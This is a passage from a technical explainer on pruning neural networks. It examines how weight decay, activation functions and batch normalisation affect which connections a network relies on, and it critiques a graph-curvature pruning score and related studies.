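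There are two qualifications. First, if two Tanh neurons have identical incoming weights and biases, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters, so weights of 0.5 and 0.5 have the same effect as 1 and 0. Farrugia-Roberts notes that networks with such redundancy are a vanishingly small share of all possible networks, but that training does not sample networks at random and may favour them. Second, Tanh is almost a straight line near zero. For a neuron that receives 0.01, multiplying the incoming weights by 10 and dividing the outgoing ones by 10 changes its contribution by only 0.3%. A Tanh network whose neurons stay in this range has nearly the same freedom to rescale its weights as a ReLU network.

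Batch normalisation, a common step in image networks, usually comes between a neuron's weighted sum and its activation function. During training it subtracts the sum's average over the current batch, divides by the standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. If all of a neuron's incoming weights grow tenfold, the average and standard deviation do too, so the result is the same apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and the outgoing weights need no adjustment. The overall scale of a neuron's incoming weights is therefore arbitrary with both Tanh and ReLU, because the normalisation happens before the activation function.

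After training, batch normalisation uses stored averages and standard deviations. When Gonon and colleagues rescaled the weights of ResNet18, they therefore also rescaled the stored averages and the learned shifts to keep the network's function unchanged. The stored values also no longer fit the network after pruning removes connections. Recomputing them before measuring accuracy can change a pruning curve, so researchers should do it for all the networks they compare or for none.

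### Concentrated reliance or a better score

Tan and colleagues found that pruning by magnitude worked much better on networks trained with stronger weight decay. The stronger decay may have made the networks rely on fewer connections. Alternatively, it may have made a connection's magnitude a better indicator of how much the network relies on it, without reducing the number of connections the network relies on.

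The second explanation can account for a better pruning curve by itself. In a small example, five ReLU neurons contribute 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 to an output. In network A, each neuron sends the value 1, so the outgoing weights equal the contributions, and deleting the two smallest weights lowers the output by 0.1. Network B is the same except that the neuron contributing 0.3 sends the value 10 through a weight of 0.03. That weight is now the smallest, so deleting the two smallest lowers the output by 0.35. Network A has the better pruning curve even though both networks rely on the five connections in the same way.

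Three measurements help to tell the explanations apart:

1. Draw pruning curves for both networks under several scores that use different information, such as magnitude, weight times gradient and SynFlow, with random deletion as a baseline.
2. Delete a random sample of connections one at a time, record how much the loss changes, and calculate the Gini coefficient and effective number of these changes, ignoring their sign.
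3. Calculate the rank correlation between each score and the measured changes.

| Result for the network with the better magnitude curve | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only the magnitude curve is better; the effects of single deletions are no more unequal; magnitude correlates better with them | Magnitude has become a better guide |
| The curves are better under all scores; the effects of single deletions are more unequal | Reliance has become concentrated |
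| The curves are better under all scores; the effects of single deletions are no more unequal | Unclear: all the scores may have improved, or more connections may be interchangeable |

In the unclear case, deleting connections in groups can show whether some are interchangeable.

If a very large network depends on a few critical weights, as OLMo-1B does, a random sample of a thousand connections will almost certainly miss them. Researchers should therefore also delete the top-ranked connections under each score and report those results separately.

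### A fair comparison

The networks should have the same architecture, training data, calibration images and input scaling. *Magnitude and Uncertainty Pruning Criterion for Neural Networks* (2019) gives the example of a model with weights of 10 and 0.1 for its two inputs. If the second input is a distance and its unit changes from metres to kilometres, its weight has to grow from 0.1 to 100 to have the same effect, and magnitude pruning then removes the weight of 10 instead.

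Each recipe also needs several training runs with different seeds, the numbers that determine the random starting weights and the order of the training examples. Tan and colleagues used three initialisations only for ReLU networks trained on CIFAR-10 without weight decay or adversarial training, so their results for other settings do not show how much a curve would vary between training runs.

Robust accuracy (accuracy under attack) can vary more between runs than clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered inputs). For a small fully connected network trained on MNIST with weight decay, Liu and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 96.98% ± 0.10 and an accuracy of 87.68% ± 0.72 under a PGD attack. Comparing robust pruning curves may therefore require more seeds than comparing clean ones.

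Adversarial training often lowers clean accuracy, so the curves may start at different heights. Liu and colleagues trained the image classifier VGG16 on CIFAR-10 and measured clean accuracy of 90.72% after standard training and 87.64% after adversarial training. Random guessing gives 10%, so if pruning reduces both networks to 80%, the first has kept 87% of its advantage over guessing (70/80.72) and the second has kept 90% (70/77.64). Stopping the standard training early could match the starting accuracies, but it would add another difference between the training recipes. It is simpler to report both the raw curves and the curves adjusted for starting accuracy and guessing.

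To find out which connections a network needs to resist attacks, researchers have to plot robust accuracy as well as clean accuracy. They also have to rerun the attack on every pruned network, because changes designed to make the full network misclassify images may not work on the pruned one. The importance scores may also need recalculating on attacked images, since a connection can be unimportant for ordinary images but necessary for altered ones.

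### Learning rate and batch size

The learning rate can affect compressibility by itself, and so can the batch size, the number of examples behind each training step. Barsbey, Sefidgaran and colleagues (2021) study this in *Heavy Tails in SGD and Compressibility of Overparametrized Neural Networks*. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, estimates the gradient from one batch at a time, so every step contains some random noise. Large steps and small batches increase the effect of the noise, and the weights can then settle into a heavy-tailed distribution, in which the chance of a weight larger than x falls only as a power of x:

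P(weight > x) ≈ c · x^(−α), with α below 2

If α is 1.5, weights larger than ten times a given size are only about 32 times rarer than weights larger than that size, so a few very large weights make up much of the total. For a Pareto distribution, the simplest of this kind, the Gini coefficient is 1/(2α − 1) when α is above 1, which gives 0.5 at α = 1.5 and 0.71 at α = 1.2.

Barsbey and colleagues prove that if the weights are heavy-tailed and become independent of one another as the network grows, the error from pruning any fixed fraction of them shrinks towards zero. This holds for deleting small weights, deleting whole neurons and simplifying the weight matrices through their singular values. They report that experiments on fully connected and convolutional networks agree with the theory.

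However, the main theorem assumes that SGD produces such weights, and the paper leaves the proof of this to future work. The theorem also measures error by how much the weights change, whereas reliance concerns how much the network's behaviour changes. The result is therefore better evidence about compressibility than about reliance.

The learning rate is still a serious concern when comparing training recipes. If adversarial training works best with a smaller learning rate than standard training, a difference between their pruning curves could come from the learning rate alone. Using the same rate for every recipe doesn't solve this, because that rate may suit one recipe and not another. Tan and colleagues used a rate of 0.002 for all their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. They also trained with Adam, and the theory for plain SGD may not apply to it.

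A better design is to train networks with each recipe at several learning rates and batch sizes, then compare the recipes both at the same settings and at each recipe's best settings. A difference that appears in both comparisons is unlikely to be a side effect of the learning rate or batch size.

### Checklist for a published claim

These questions help in judging a claim that a training choice concentrates or spreads reliance:

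- **Did the researchers delete connections, or only look at the weights?** In a network with ReLU or batch normalisation, the sizes of the weights are weak evidence.
- **Did they retrain after pruning?** If so, the result is only indirect evidence of what the original network relied on.
- **Does the result hold under several scores?** An improvement under magnitude alone may only mean that magnitude has become a better guide.
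- **Did they check a sample of connections by direct removal?** Without this, it is hard to rule out that all the scores improved together.
- **How many connections survive in each layer?** A sudden drop in accuracy may come from layer collapse.
- **Do the networks share an architecture, training data, input scaling and calibration images?** Any difference here could explain the result.
- **How many seeds did they use for each recipe?** The gap between recipes should be clearly larger than the variation within each one.
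- **Did they vary or tune the learning rate and batch size?** If not, the result may depend on the settings they happened to choose.
- **Did the networks start with the same clean accuracy?** If not, the curves need adjusting for the gap.
- **If the claim concerns robustness, is there a pruning curve for robust accuracy?** It should state the attack and the limit ε, and the researchers should have attacked each pruned network afresh.

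## A graph-based score tested on networks trained in six ways

Tan and colleagues trained small image classifiers in three ways (plainly, with weight decay and with adversarial training), each with ReLU and with Tanh as the activation function, and pruned all of them without retraining. They wanted to test a new importance score, neural curvature, rather than compare the training methods, so what we can learn about training from their results depends on whether the score works the same way on all six kinds of network.

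### Curvature of an edge in a graph

Neural curvature builds on Ollivier-Ricci curvature, which detects bottlenecks in a graph. Take an edge between nodes u and v. Spread one unit of mass over the neighbours of u, then find the cheapest way to move it until it lies on the neighbours of v instead. The curvature of the edge is

κ(u, v) = 1 − W(mᵤ, mᵥ) / d(u, v)

Here mᵤ and mᵥ are the two distributions of mass, and d(u, v) is the distance between u and v. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest possible total of mass times distance moved when turning one distribution into the other.

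Suppose that every edge has length 1 and that the mass divides equally among a node's neighbours. Let the edge from u to v be a bridge, the only link between two parts of a graph, and let each end have two further neighbours. At the start, one third of the mass is on v and one third on each of u's other neighbours. At the end, one third has to be on u and one third on each of v's other neighbours. The cheapest plan has three moves:

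- one third from v to one of v's other neighbours, over a distance of 1
- one third from one of u's other neighbours to u, over a distance of 1
- one third from u's remaining neighbour to v's remaining neighbour, across the bridge, over a distance of 3.

The total cost is (1 + 1 + 3)/3 = 5/3, so the curvature is 1 − 5/3 = −2/3.

Suppose u and v are two corners of a triangle whose third corner is t. Half of the mass starts on v and half on t, and it has to end up half on u and half on t. The half on t can stay there while the other half moves one edge from v to u, so the average distance moved is 1/2 and the curvature is 1 − 1/2 = +1/2.

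An edge thus has negative curvature when transport between its two neighbourhoods has to cross it, and positive curvature when the neighbourhoods overlap or are connected by other short routes. Such a bridge has more negative curvature when there are more nodes behind it. In an example from Tan and colleagues, an edge with four other neighbours at one end and two at the other has a curvature of −0.93.

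Glass, Spasov and Liò (2020), in *RicciNets*, had already used this kind of curvature to prune neural networks, but before training. They started from randomly wired graphs of 32 nodes and used curvature to help remove links, then turned each graph into an image classifier and trained it. After four passes through the CIFAR-10 training images, classifiers with about 42% of their weights remaining reached an accuracy of 87.6%, compared with 85.2% without pruning and 84.8% after pruning by magnitude. Because the graphs had no trained weights when they were pruned, the result is about which wiring is worth training rather than which connections a trained network relies on.

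### From graph curvature to neural curvature

To apply curvature to a trained network, Tan and colleagues first give each connection a length of 1/|w|, where w is its weight. A connection with a weight of 2 has a length of 0.5, and one with a weight of 0.1 has a length of 10. They compare connections to roads, with the weight as the road's capacity.

For a connection from neuron u to neuron v, the mass starts on the neurons that feed u and has to reach the neurons that v feeds. Each neuron's share of the mass depends on its activation (its output) for the current input image. The calculation rescales the absolute activations in the layer to run from 0 to 1, with a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. It then takes the reciprocal r of each value and makes the neuron's share proportional to exp(−r²). For example, activations of 4, 2 and 0 become shares of about 95%, 5% and practically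 nothing. Most of the mass therefore lies on the few most active neurons in the layer, whatever the training method.

The activation function enters through a factor

β(z) = σ(z)/z

where z is the neuron's weighted sum and σ is the activation function. β is the fraction of the sum that gets through. With ReLU it is 1 for a positive sum and 0 for a negative one. With Tanh it is 0.76 at z = 1, 0.48 at z = 2 and 0.20 at z = 5. Dividing the cost of the connection by β gives the distance d in the curvature formula. In a ReLU network the calculation uses the lower β of the two neurons that the connection joins, and in a Tanh network it uses the β of the receiving neuron.

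This factor is more accurate than a gradient when a neuron is saturated. In the earlier example of a Tanh neuron with a single connection that contributes 5, the gradient estimate of the effect of deleting that connection was about 0.0009, while the true effect was 0.9999. Multiplying the contribution by β gives the true effect exactly, because β(z) · z = σ(z). The match is not exact when the neuron has a bias or other incoming connections.

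Finally, the calculation leaves a fraction α of the mass on u and v themselves and distributes only the remaining 1 − α over their neighbours. This follows a refinement of Ollivier-Ricci curvature for graphs with unequal weights. At α = 1 all the mass moves from u to v, the cost equals the distance, and every edge has a curvature of zero. The useful quantity is the rate at which the curvature approaches zero:

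κ = limit, as α approaches 1, of κ_α / (1 − α)

Tan and colleagues compute it at α = 0.9 and say that the value changes little beyond that point.

Every connection has a curvature for each image in the calibration set, and its score is the lowest of these values, so adding images can lower the score but never raise it. A convolutional weight corresponds to many edges, so its score is the lowest value across all of its edges and all images. Pruning removes the connections with the highest scores first. A connection that matters for one calibration image therefore counts as important even if it does nothing for the others.

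### A worked example

Consider a network in which neuron a feeds u and u′, each of these feeds both v and v′, and v and v′ both feed c. All neurons are active ReLUs. All weights are 1 except the one from u to v. In a network this simple, the limit works out as

κ = 2 − (r₁ + r₂)/d

where d is the cost of the connection from u to v, r₁ is the cost of the cheapest route from a to v, and r₂ is the cost of the cheapest route from u to c. The last column of the table shows the curvature if u′ and v′ do not exist, so that every route has to use the connection.

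| Weight from u to v | Cost d | Curvature with other routes | Curvature without other routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | −4 | −4 |
| 1 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.6 | −0.2 |

A weak connection's score depends on whether there is a shorter route around it. A weight of 0.1 has clearly positive curvature if there is such a route and slightly negative curvature if there isn't, although its magnitude is the same in both cases. Strong connections have the same curvature either way, so two equally strong routes that do the same job both count as important. This avoids deleting both, but it also means that the score does not show that one of them is redundant.

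The example also shows that neural curvature has the same rescaling problem as weight magnitude. In a ReLU network, multiplying the incoming weight of u by 10 and dividing both its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the output unchanged. If the weight from u to v was 1, its cost is now 10, the lowest-cost route from a to v still costs 2, and the lowest-cost route from u to c costs 11. The curvature rises from −2 to 2 − 13/10 = 0.7, so a connection that looked important now looks dispensable. Halving every weight in the network doubles every cost, which leaves the ratio unchanged. Weight decay can therefore change the curvatures in this example only if it shrinks some weights by a larger factor than others.

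The score also does not use the loss or the correct label. It is calculated from the absolute values of weights and activations, so it does not show when two contributions cancel, and a connection that supports the wrong answer scores as high as an equally strong one that supports the right answer.

### Connections that ReLU switches off

When a ReLU neuron at either end of a connection is inactive, β is 0 and the connection's cost d is infinite, so its curvature needs a separate rule. Tan and colleagues prove that the terms divided by d vanish as d grows. The curvature therefore approaches 2 for a connection between hidden layers and 1 for a connection in the first or last layer, where the formula is 1 − r/d because only one side has neighbours to move mass to or from. Tan and colleagues use these limits as the curvature of any connection that ReLU has switched off.

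A connection's position therefore affects its rank. No connection in the first or last layer can score above 1. The weak but active connection in the table has a curvature of 1.6, so pruning would remove it before a first-layer connection that is inactive on every calibration image.

Tanh never triggers the rule, because its β approaches zero as the sum grows but never reaches zero. In a ReLU network, the rule can produce a group of connections with a curvature of exactly 1 or 2, namely those that are switched off on every calibration image. If a ReLU network had more connections with positive curvature than a Tanh network, the definition alone could therefore explain the difference.

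Tanh and ReLU networks also distribute mass differently. Tanh outputs cannot exceed 1 in size, so neurons in a mostly saturated layer tend to have activations of similar size and divide the mass fairly evenly. ReLU outputs have no upper limit, so a few very active neurons can take nearly all the mass. Pruning curves for the two kinds of network are still comparable because they depend only on the order of the scores, but the score may rank connections better in one kind than in the other.

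The definition is also inconsistent in a way that affects Tanh networks. The paper states that the transport cost W uses the plain cost 1/|w| and that the factor β applies only to the distance in the denominator. Taken literally, this makes the limit infinite whenever β is below 1, because W approaches 1/|w| while the denominator is larger, so κ_α no longer goes to zero. The proof of the rule for inactive neurons applies β to the transport cost as well, which keeps the limit finite. Suppose the connection of weight 1 in the example, which has a curvature of −2, leads to a Tanh neuron with a β of 0.5. At α = 0.9, the literal definition gives a curvature of +4. If the higher cost also applies to transport over that one connection, the result is 0.

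The remark that curvature changes little beyond α = 0.9 fits the version in the proof, because the literal version would grow about tenfold between α = 0.9 and α = 0.99 for a saturated neuron. The published code could show which version produced the Tanh results. The choice of version doesn't affect ReLU networks, because β is 1 for every active connection and the special rule covers the rest.

### The networks and the pruning test

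The main experiments combine three training methods with two activation functions on two datasets, which makes twelve settings:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | A small convolutional network based on LeNet-5, a design from 1998 | VGG9-lite, a reduced version of the VGG design |
| Training methods | Plain, weight decay, adversarial | Plain, weight decay, adversarial |
| Activation functions | ReLU, Tanh | ReLU, Tanh |
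| Strength of weight decay | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| PGD limit in adversarial training | 0.1, with pixel values from 0 to 1 | 2/255, with pixel values from 0 to 1 |
| Calibration images | 100 (ten per digit) | 10 (one per class) |

Tan and colleagues extended the tests to CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, using one calibration image per class. They did not use adversarial training on this dataset.

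For each network, the researchers ranked the connections by the graph-based score, removed them step by step and measured accuracy on the test images. They did the same with existing scores. Magnitude and SNIP ranked all the connections once, while SynFlow recomputed its scores over 100 rounds. The researchers also tested SynFlow on the Tanh networks, although it was not designed for them.

### Removing the least and the most important connections

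When Tan and colleagues removed the connections with the highest curvature first, accuracy stayed almost the same over a long stretch of removals, but it fell sharply when they removed the most negative ones first. They report this pattern for all the training methods and both activation functions. In the plainly trained MNIST network with ReLU, accuracy held while they removed connections with positive curvature and dropped noticeably only once the curvature of the removed connections was close to zero or negative.

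This is good evidence that the score separates connections the network needs from those it doesn't, but weaker evidence for a bottleneck. In the worked example, the strongest weights have the most negative curvature whether or not other routes exist. Removing the largest weights first would probably ruin most networks too. Comparing that order with removing the most negatively curved connections first would show how much curvature adds beyond weight size.

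The long flat stretch also suggests that many connections in these networks are unnecessary as a group, as one would expect if reliance were concentrated. But the stretch appears after every kind of training, so its presence alone does not show that any of the methods concentrates or spreads reliance. To show that, one would need to know how far the stretch extends in each setting.

How curvature compares with other scores depends on the dataset. On MNIST, curvature did only about as well as magnitude, the best of the older scores there. Tan and colleagues attribute this to the network's small size, which leaves little redundancy for a better score to reveal. On CIFAR-10, curvature was clearly better than the alternatives for most networks, especially after plain and adversarial training. Magnitude also did well in networks trained with weight decay.

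A test on single layers helps to explain the CIFAR-10 result. In the plainly trained ReLU network, curvature and magnitude gave similar results when pruning was done one layer at a time. Curvature was much better only when each score ranked connections across the whole network. Its main advantage in that network therefore seems to be making layers comparable, rather than finding important small weights within a layer. This matches the formula, which divides the costs of the surrounding routes by the cost of the connection itself. A poor magnitude curve for a whole network can therefore result from different weight scales across layers, so it doesn't by itself show that reliance is spread across many connections.

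Tan and colleagues also tested the parts of the score separately on this network. Graph curvature computed from the weights alone did much worse than versions that used either the activations or the factor β, so data from the calibration images improves the ranking. One image per class was enough to recover most of the result. With more images, they could remove more connections before accuracy suffered, but accuracy fell faster near the end.

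### Stronger weight decay and pruning by magnitude

In a further experiment on CIFAR-10, Tan and colleagues trained ReLU versions of VGG9-lite with weight decay strengths of 0.00001, 0.0001 and 0.001. For Tanh, they used 0.00001, 0.0001 and a mixture of the two, which gave higher accuracy. Because they used 0.001 only with ReLU, the experiment cannot show whether decay that strong has the same effect with Tanh.

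Pruning by magnitude improved substantially as weight decay increased. Curvature remained about as good as magnitude with ReLU, but was slightly worse towards the end of the curve with Tanh and stronger decay.

The paper is slightly inconsistent about how curvature and magnitude compare under weight decay. It describes curvature as comparable to magnitude in every setting when discussing the main experiments, but later says that magnitude can equal or exceed curvature in the decay experiment. The second statement is safer to rely on because that experiment varied weight decay systematically. Even so, magnitude does not always do as well as curvature under weight decay. The CIFAR-100 training also included weight decay, and curvature was better there by a wide margin.

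Tan and colleagues think the improvement reflects a change in the network, in which weight decay pushes unimportant weights towards zero and so compresses the paths that carry the data. The results fit this explanation, but they also fit the alternative described earlier, that magnitude has merely become a better guide. The curvature curve would have to improve with weight decay as well to support the stronger claim. Even that would not be conclusive, because curvature is calculated from the sizes of the weights.

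The optimiser, Adam with a learning rate of 0.002, may have contributed to the effect. If the decay acted separately from Adam's scaling, as in AdamW, a strength of 0.0001 would remove one five-millionth of a weight at each step. A weight with no other updates would then take about 3.5 million steps to halve, and small classifiers rarely train for that long. The substantial effect therefore suggests that the "weight decay" was the penalty that Adam rescales, which shrinks weights with a history of small gradients more than the rest. Weights that barely affect the loss would then end up smallest, making magnitude a better guide to which weights matter.

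Tan and colleagues note that stronger weight decay usually lowered accuracy and required considerably more training. The networks in this comparison therefore differ in more than the size of their weights.

### Cost of the calculation

Scoring a small classifier by neural curvature takes about 1,060 seconds per calibration image, which adds up to almost three hours for ten images and more than a day for 100. Computing the transport cost is the slow part, because it requires solving a separate optimisation problem for every edge and every image, and a single convolutional weight can correspond to many edges. Finding the shortest routes is easier because data flows through the network in one direction, so a program can compute the routes layer by layer on a graphics processor.

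Tan and colleagues first removed 43.6% of one network's parameters by magnitude and used curvature only for the rest. This saves time because there are fewer edges to score and fewer routes to consider for each one. They report that it makes the method considerably more practical without losing its ability to find the main paths.

This shortcut is reasonable for compressing a network but risky for comparing training methods. The first stage removes small weights that matter before their curvature is considered. If magnitude indicates importance better after weight decay, the first stage will do less damage to networks trained that way, and the final curves will differ even if curvature ranks the remaining connections equally well in every network.

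### How well the study supports a comparison of training methods

The checklist for published claims gives a mixed picture:

| Question | Answer for this study |
|---|---|
| Did the researchers delete connections? | Yes |
| Did they retrain afterwards? | No, so the results concern the original networks |
| Did they use several scores? | Yes, but without random deletion as a baseline |
| Did they check a sample of connections by direct removal? | No |
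| Did they look at separate layers? | Yes, with separate pruning curves for the layers of several networks |
| Do the networks share an architecture and data? | Yes, within each dataset |
| How many seeds did they use? | Three, for one setting only |
| Did they vary the learning rate? | No, it was 0.002 throughout |
| Did they adjust for different starting accuracies? | No |
| Is there a pruning curve for robust accuracy? | No |

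The greatest gap is that the study reports no measure of concentration for each training method, such as the fraction of connections that can be removed before accuracy falls by a fixed amount. The pruning curves could be used to compare networks under the same score, but the paper instead uses them to compare scores on the same network.

The conclusions about adversarial training are especially limited because the perturbation limit on CIFAR-10 was 2/255, a quarter of the 8/255 that Mądry and colleagues used on the same dataset. Training against such small changes may produce a network close to a plainly trained one, so similar pruning curves for the two would not rule out a larger effect at the usual 8/255.

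The test also used only ordinary images to compute the scores and measure accuracy, so a connection that the network relies on only under attack would appear unimportant.

Tan and colleagues plan to apply the score to adversarial training itself, for instance by concentrating on connections that a network does not yet use. This assumes that those connections are free for new uses. One could test this first by pruning the existing adversarially trained networks again and measuring robust accuracy at each step. If robust accuracy fell earlier than ordinary accuracy, some of the connections that look unused would already be helping the network resist attacks.

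## What weight decay does

Tan and colleagues found that magnitude pruning works better after stronger weight decay, but this does not establish whether such networks also rely on fewer connections. The answer may differ between parts of a network. Weight decay tends to spread the computation over many weights within a single layer, but it can remove whole neurons across two layers with a ReLU between them.

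### How a weight shrinks and where it settles

If the loss does not depend on a weight, the gradient is zero and only the decay acts. After t steps the weight is

w_t = (1 − ηλ)ᵗ · w₀

Under weight decay alone, a weight trained with plain SGD halves about every 0.693/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, that is about 13,900 steps. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so with batches of 128 the weight halves about every 35 passes through the data, and about 2% of it is left after 200 passes. Most training runs lower the learning rate during training, which slows the shrinking.

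A weight that the examples support stops shrinking when the two parts of the update cancel:

∂L/∂w = −λw

Suppose the loss is lowest when a weight w equals w*, and rises on either side as ½h(w − w*)², where h measures how steeply it rises. With weight decay of strength λ, the weight settles at w* · h/(h + λ). If λ = 0.01, a weight with h = 1 settles at 99% of w*, one with h = 0.01 at half, and one with h = 0.0001 at 1%. Decay shrinks the weights that matter least by the largest proportion, so magnitude becomes a better guide to which weights the network relies on, even if those are the same weights as before.

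Multiplying both sides of the balance by w shows that weight times gradient equals −λw², so SNIP's score, the absolute value of that product, is λw². Once plain gradient descent has fully converged, SNIP computed on the whole training set therefore ranks all connections in the same order as magnitude does. If stronger decay improves both pruning curves, they are not independent evidence that reliance has become concentrated.

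### Many small weights within one layer

Suppose ten connections into a neuron each carry the value 1, and their weighted sum must be 1. One weight of 1 and nine of 0 give an L2 penalty of λ/2, while ten weights of 0.1 give only λ/20, because the penalty depends on the square of each weight. Weight decay therefore spreads the neuron's reliance across inputs that carry the same information.

When the inputs are unequal, the weights that give a required total with the smallest L2 penalty are proportional to the inputs. If two connections carry inputs of 3 and 1 and the total again has to be 1, the best weights are 0.3 and 0.1. The stronger input then contributes 0.9 and the weaker one 0.1. An L2 penalty on one layer does not favor setting a useful weight exactly to zero.

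### Fewer neurons across two layers

Now take a hidden ReLU neuron with incoming weights w (counting its bias as one of them) and one outgoing weight a. Rescaling it, by multiplying w by a positive number c and dividing a by c, changes the penalty but not the function. Leaving out the factor λ, the penalty is

P(c) = ½(c²‖w‖² + a²/c²)

where ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared incoming weights. The derivative is zero when c² = |a|/‖w‖. Both terms are then equal, and the penalty is

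P = |a|‖w‖

If ‖w‖ = 10 and a = 0.1, the penalty starts at ½(100 + 0.01), or about 50. The best c is 0.1, which makes both ‖w‖ and a equal to 1 and lowers the penalty to 1 without changing what the neuron computes.

Training with decay makes this adjustment gradually. In the limit of small steps, the gradient of the loss leaves the difference ‖w‖² − a² unchanged, while decay shrinks it twice as fast as it shrinks a single weight. At the settings above, the difference halves about every 6,900 steps. Decay therefore removes much of the arbitrary scaling that makes a weight's magnitude an unreliable guide to its importance in ReLU networks. An outgoing weight of 0.1 looked dispensable, although deleting it would have removed the neuron's effect on the output. After the adjustment, the same connection has a weight of 1.

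The new form of the penalty can also remove neurons. If a neuron's strength is s = |a|‖w‖, the penalty λs has slope λ at every strength, whereas the slope of a squared penalty falls to zero as s does. A weak neuron's strength therefore falls to zero unless increasing it lowers the loss by more than λ per unit of strength.

Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, solve a simple case exactly. They consider two layers with no activation function between them and uncorrelated inputs of equal size. The data determine a set of independent patterns, each of which the network would learn with some strength s if there were no decay. With decay, the two layers learn each pattern with strength s − λ, or not at all if λ is at least s. A single layer would learn every pattern with strength s/(1 + λ). For λ = 0.3 this gives:

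| Strength without decay | One layer with decay | Two layers with decay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.31 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 0.77 | 0.7 |
| Effective number of patterns: 4.1 | 4.1 | 3.0 |

Weight decay scales down every pattern in a one-layer network without changing their relative shares. In a two-layer network, it eliminates the weakest pattern and increases the strongest pattern's share.

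This concentration has limits. The penalty on a surviving neuron depends on ‖w‖, so the neuron's incoming weights still tend to be many and small. Decay also penalizes a single neuron as much as a set of exact duplicates with the same total strength. In the earlier toy example, the concentrated network has one working neuron of strength 1 and the spread network has ten of strength 0.1 each, so their penalties are equal and decay would not turn the spread network into the concentrated one.

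Weight decay encourages neurons to merge when they compute different functions of the same inputs. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are never negative, and one neuron passes on x₁ while another passes on x₂, each with weights of 1. Their combined penalty is 2. A single neuron that adds x₁ and x₂ has the same effect with a penalty of 1.41.

### Tanh and batch normalisation

Tanh neurons cannot be rescaled in this way unless their input sums stay near zero, so a penalty of 50 on a strong Tanh neuron can fall only if the function it computes changes. Weak Tanh neurons are almost linear and can still disappear. The theory therefore predicts that weak neurons disappear with both activation functions, but that strong neurons can be rebalanced without changing the function they compute only with ReLU.

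Because batch normalisation cancels out the overall size of a neuron's incoming weights, shrinking them does not weaken the neuron. Weight decay shrinks the weights and training updates enlarge them, so their size settles where the two effects balance. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) reports that this size depends on the size of the gradients when Adam uses an L2 penalty, but not under AdamW. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) reports steadier weight sizes when the strength of the decay follows the learning rate. The size of the weights in normalised layers therefore partly reflects the optimiser and its schedule, and small weights do not show that the network relies on them less.

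With batch normalisation, weight decay can still remove neurons if it also acts on γ, the learned scale. The ReLU argument then applies to γ and the outgoing weights, and a neuron disappears when its γ reaches zero.

### Filters that switch off

Mehta, Kim and Theobalt (2018), in *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks*, observed this in practice. They trained an image classifier with seven convolutional layers, batch normalisation and ReLU. A filter is a set of weights that the network applies at every position in the image, and this network had 1,856 of them. The researchers counted a filter as inactive if its γ was below 0.001. They averaged the following CIFAR-10 results over three runs:

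| Optimiser | Form of decay | Strength | Inactive filters | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | none | 0 | 0% | 11.0% |
| Adam | L2 penalty | 0.00001 | 48% | 10.7% |
| Adam | L2 penalty | 0.0001 | 70% | 10.5% |
| Adam | L2 penalty | 0.001 | 83% | 13.1% |
| Adam | separate decay | 0.0001 | 40% | 11.2% |
| Adam | separate decay | 0.0005 | 81% | 18.1% |
| SGD | L2 penalty | 0.0001 | 0% | 11.8% |
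| SGD | L2 penalty | 0.001 | 27% | 21.8% |

Strengths are not directly comparable between the two forms of decay, because separate decay here removes the stated fraction of each weight at every step, while the L2 penalty first passes through the optimiser. Comparing runs with similar test error is fairer. On CIFAR-10, the best L2 run with Adam lost 70% of its filters, compared with 40% for separate decay. On CIFAR-100, the losses were 47% with L2 and 3% with separate decay. Networks trained with SGD lost filters only at strengths that clearly raised the error.

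The two forms differ because Adam also rescales the L2 penalty. If G is the typical size of a weight's gradients, and the penalty's gradient is small compared with G, the weight shrinks by a fraction of about ηλ/G per step. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.0001, a weight with gradients of around 0.01 halves in about 69,000 steps, and one with gradients of around 0.0001 halves in about 690. AdamW shrinks both weights by the same fraction per step, and it needs a much larger λ to have a comparable effect. This is one reason a λ of 0.1 is normal for language models but would be extreme as an L2 penalty.

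Mehta and colleagues found that in the later layers, Adam also tended to learn filters that respond to only a few images. Such a filter receives few updates from the examples, while the decay acts on it at every step. Larger batches updated these filters more often and kept some of them from becoming inactive. On CIFAR-100, the share of inactive filters fell from 57% with batches of 20 to 29% with batches of 160. Replacing ReLU with Leaky ReLU, which lets a small signal through for negative sums, lowered the share only from 47% to 41%, so ReLU neurons that get stuck at zero by accident are not the main cause.

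In the CIFAR-100 network trained with Adam and an L2 penalty of 0.0001, the researchers removed the inactive filters, which held 74% of the convolutional weights, and the test error stayed at 36.6%. The network therefore relied on at most the remaining 26%. This does not show that weight decay reduced the number of weights the network relied on, because a network trained without decay may have active filters that it could equally well do without. Pruning both networks to the same size would have settled whether decay had this effect.

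Several other results suggest that weight decay mostly removes surplus capacity. When Mehta and colleagues narrowed the network from roughly 1,860 filters to 960 and then 480, the inactive share on CIFAR-10 fell from 70% to 51% and then 23%. The number of active filters went from about 560 to 470 and then 370, so it fell by only about a third while the network shrank by almost three quarters. Harder tasks also left a smaller share of filters inactive. On pictures of 30 kinds of object, 70% were inactive when the background was plain and 57% when it was cluttered. On ImageNet, which is much more varied, almost none were inactive.

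These 2018 results come from small image networks. They support the unit-level argument, but weight decay probably has a smaller effect in today's large models, most of which use AdamW and have little spare capacity for their task.

### Low rank is different from few connections

A second line of research measures the rank of the weight matrices, which is the number of independent patterns a layer can pass on. A matrix of rank r is a sum of r simple matrices, each formed from one list of input weights and one list of output weights. Strict rank includes even very weak patterns, so researchers count only the singular values (the strengths of the patterns) that are not negligible.

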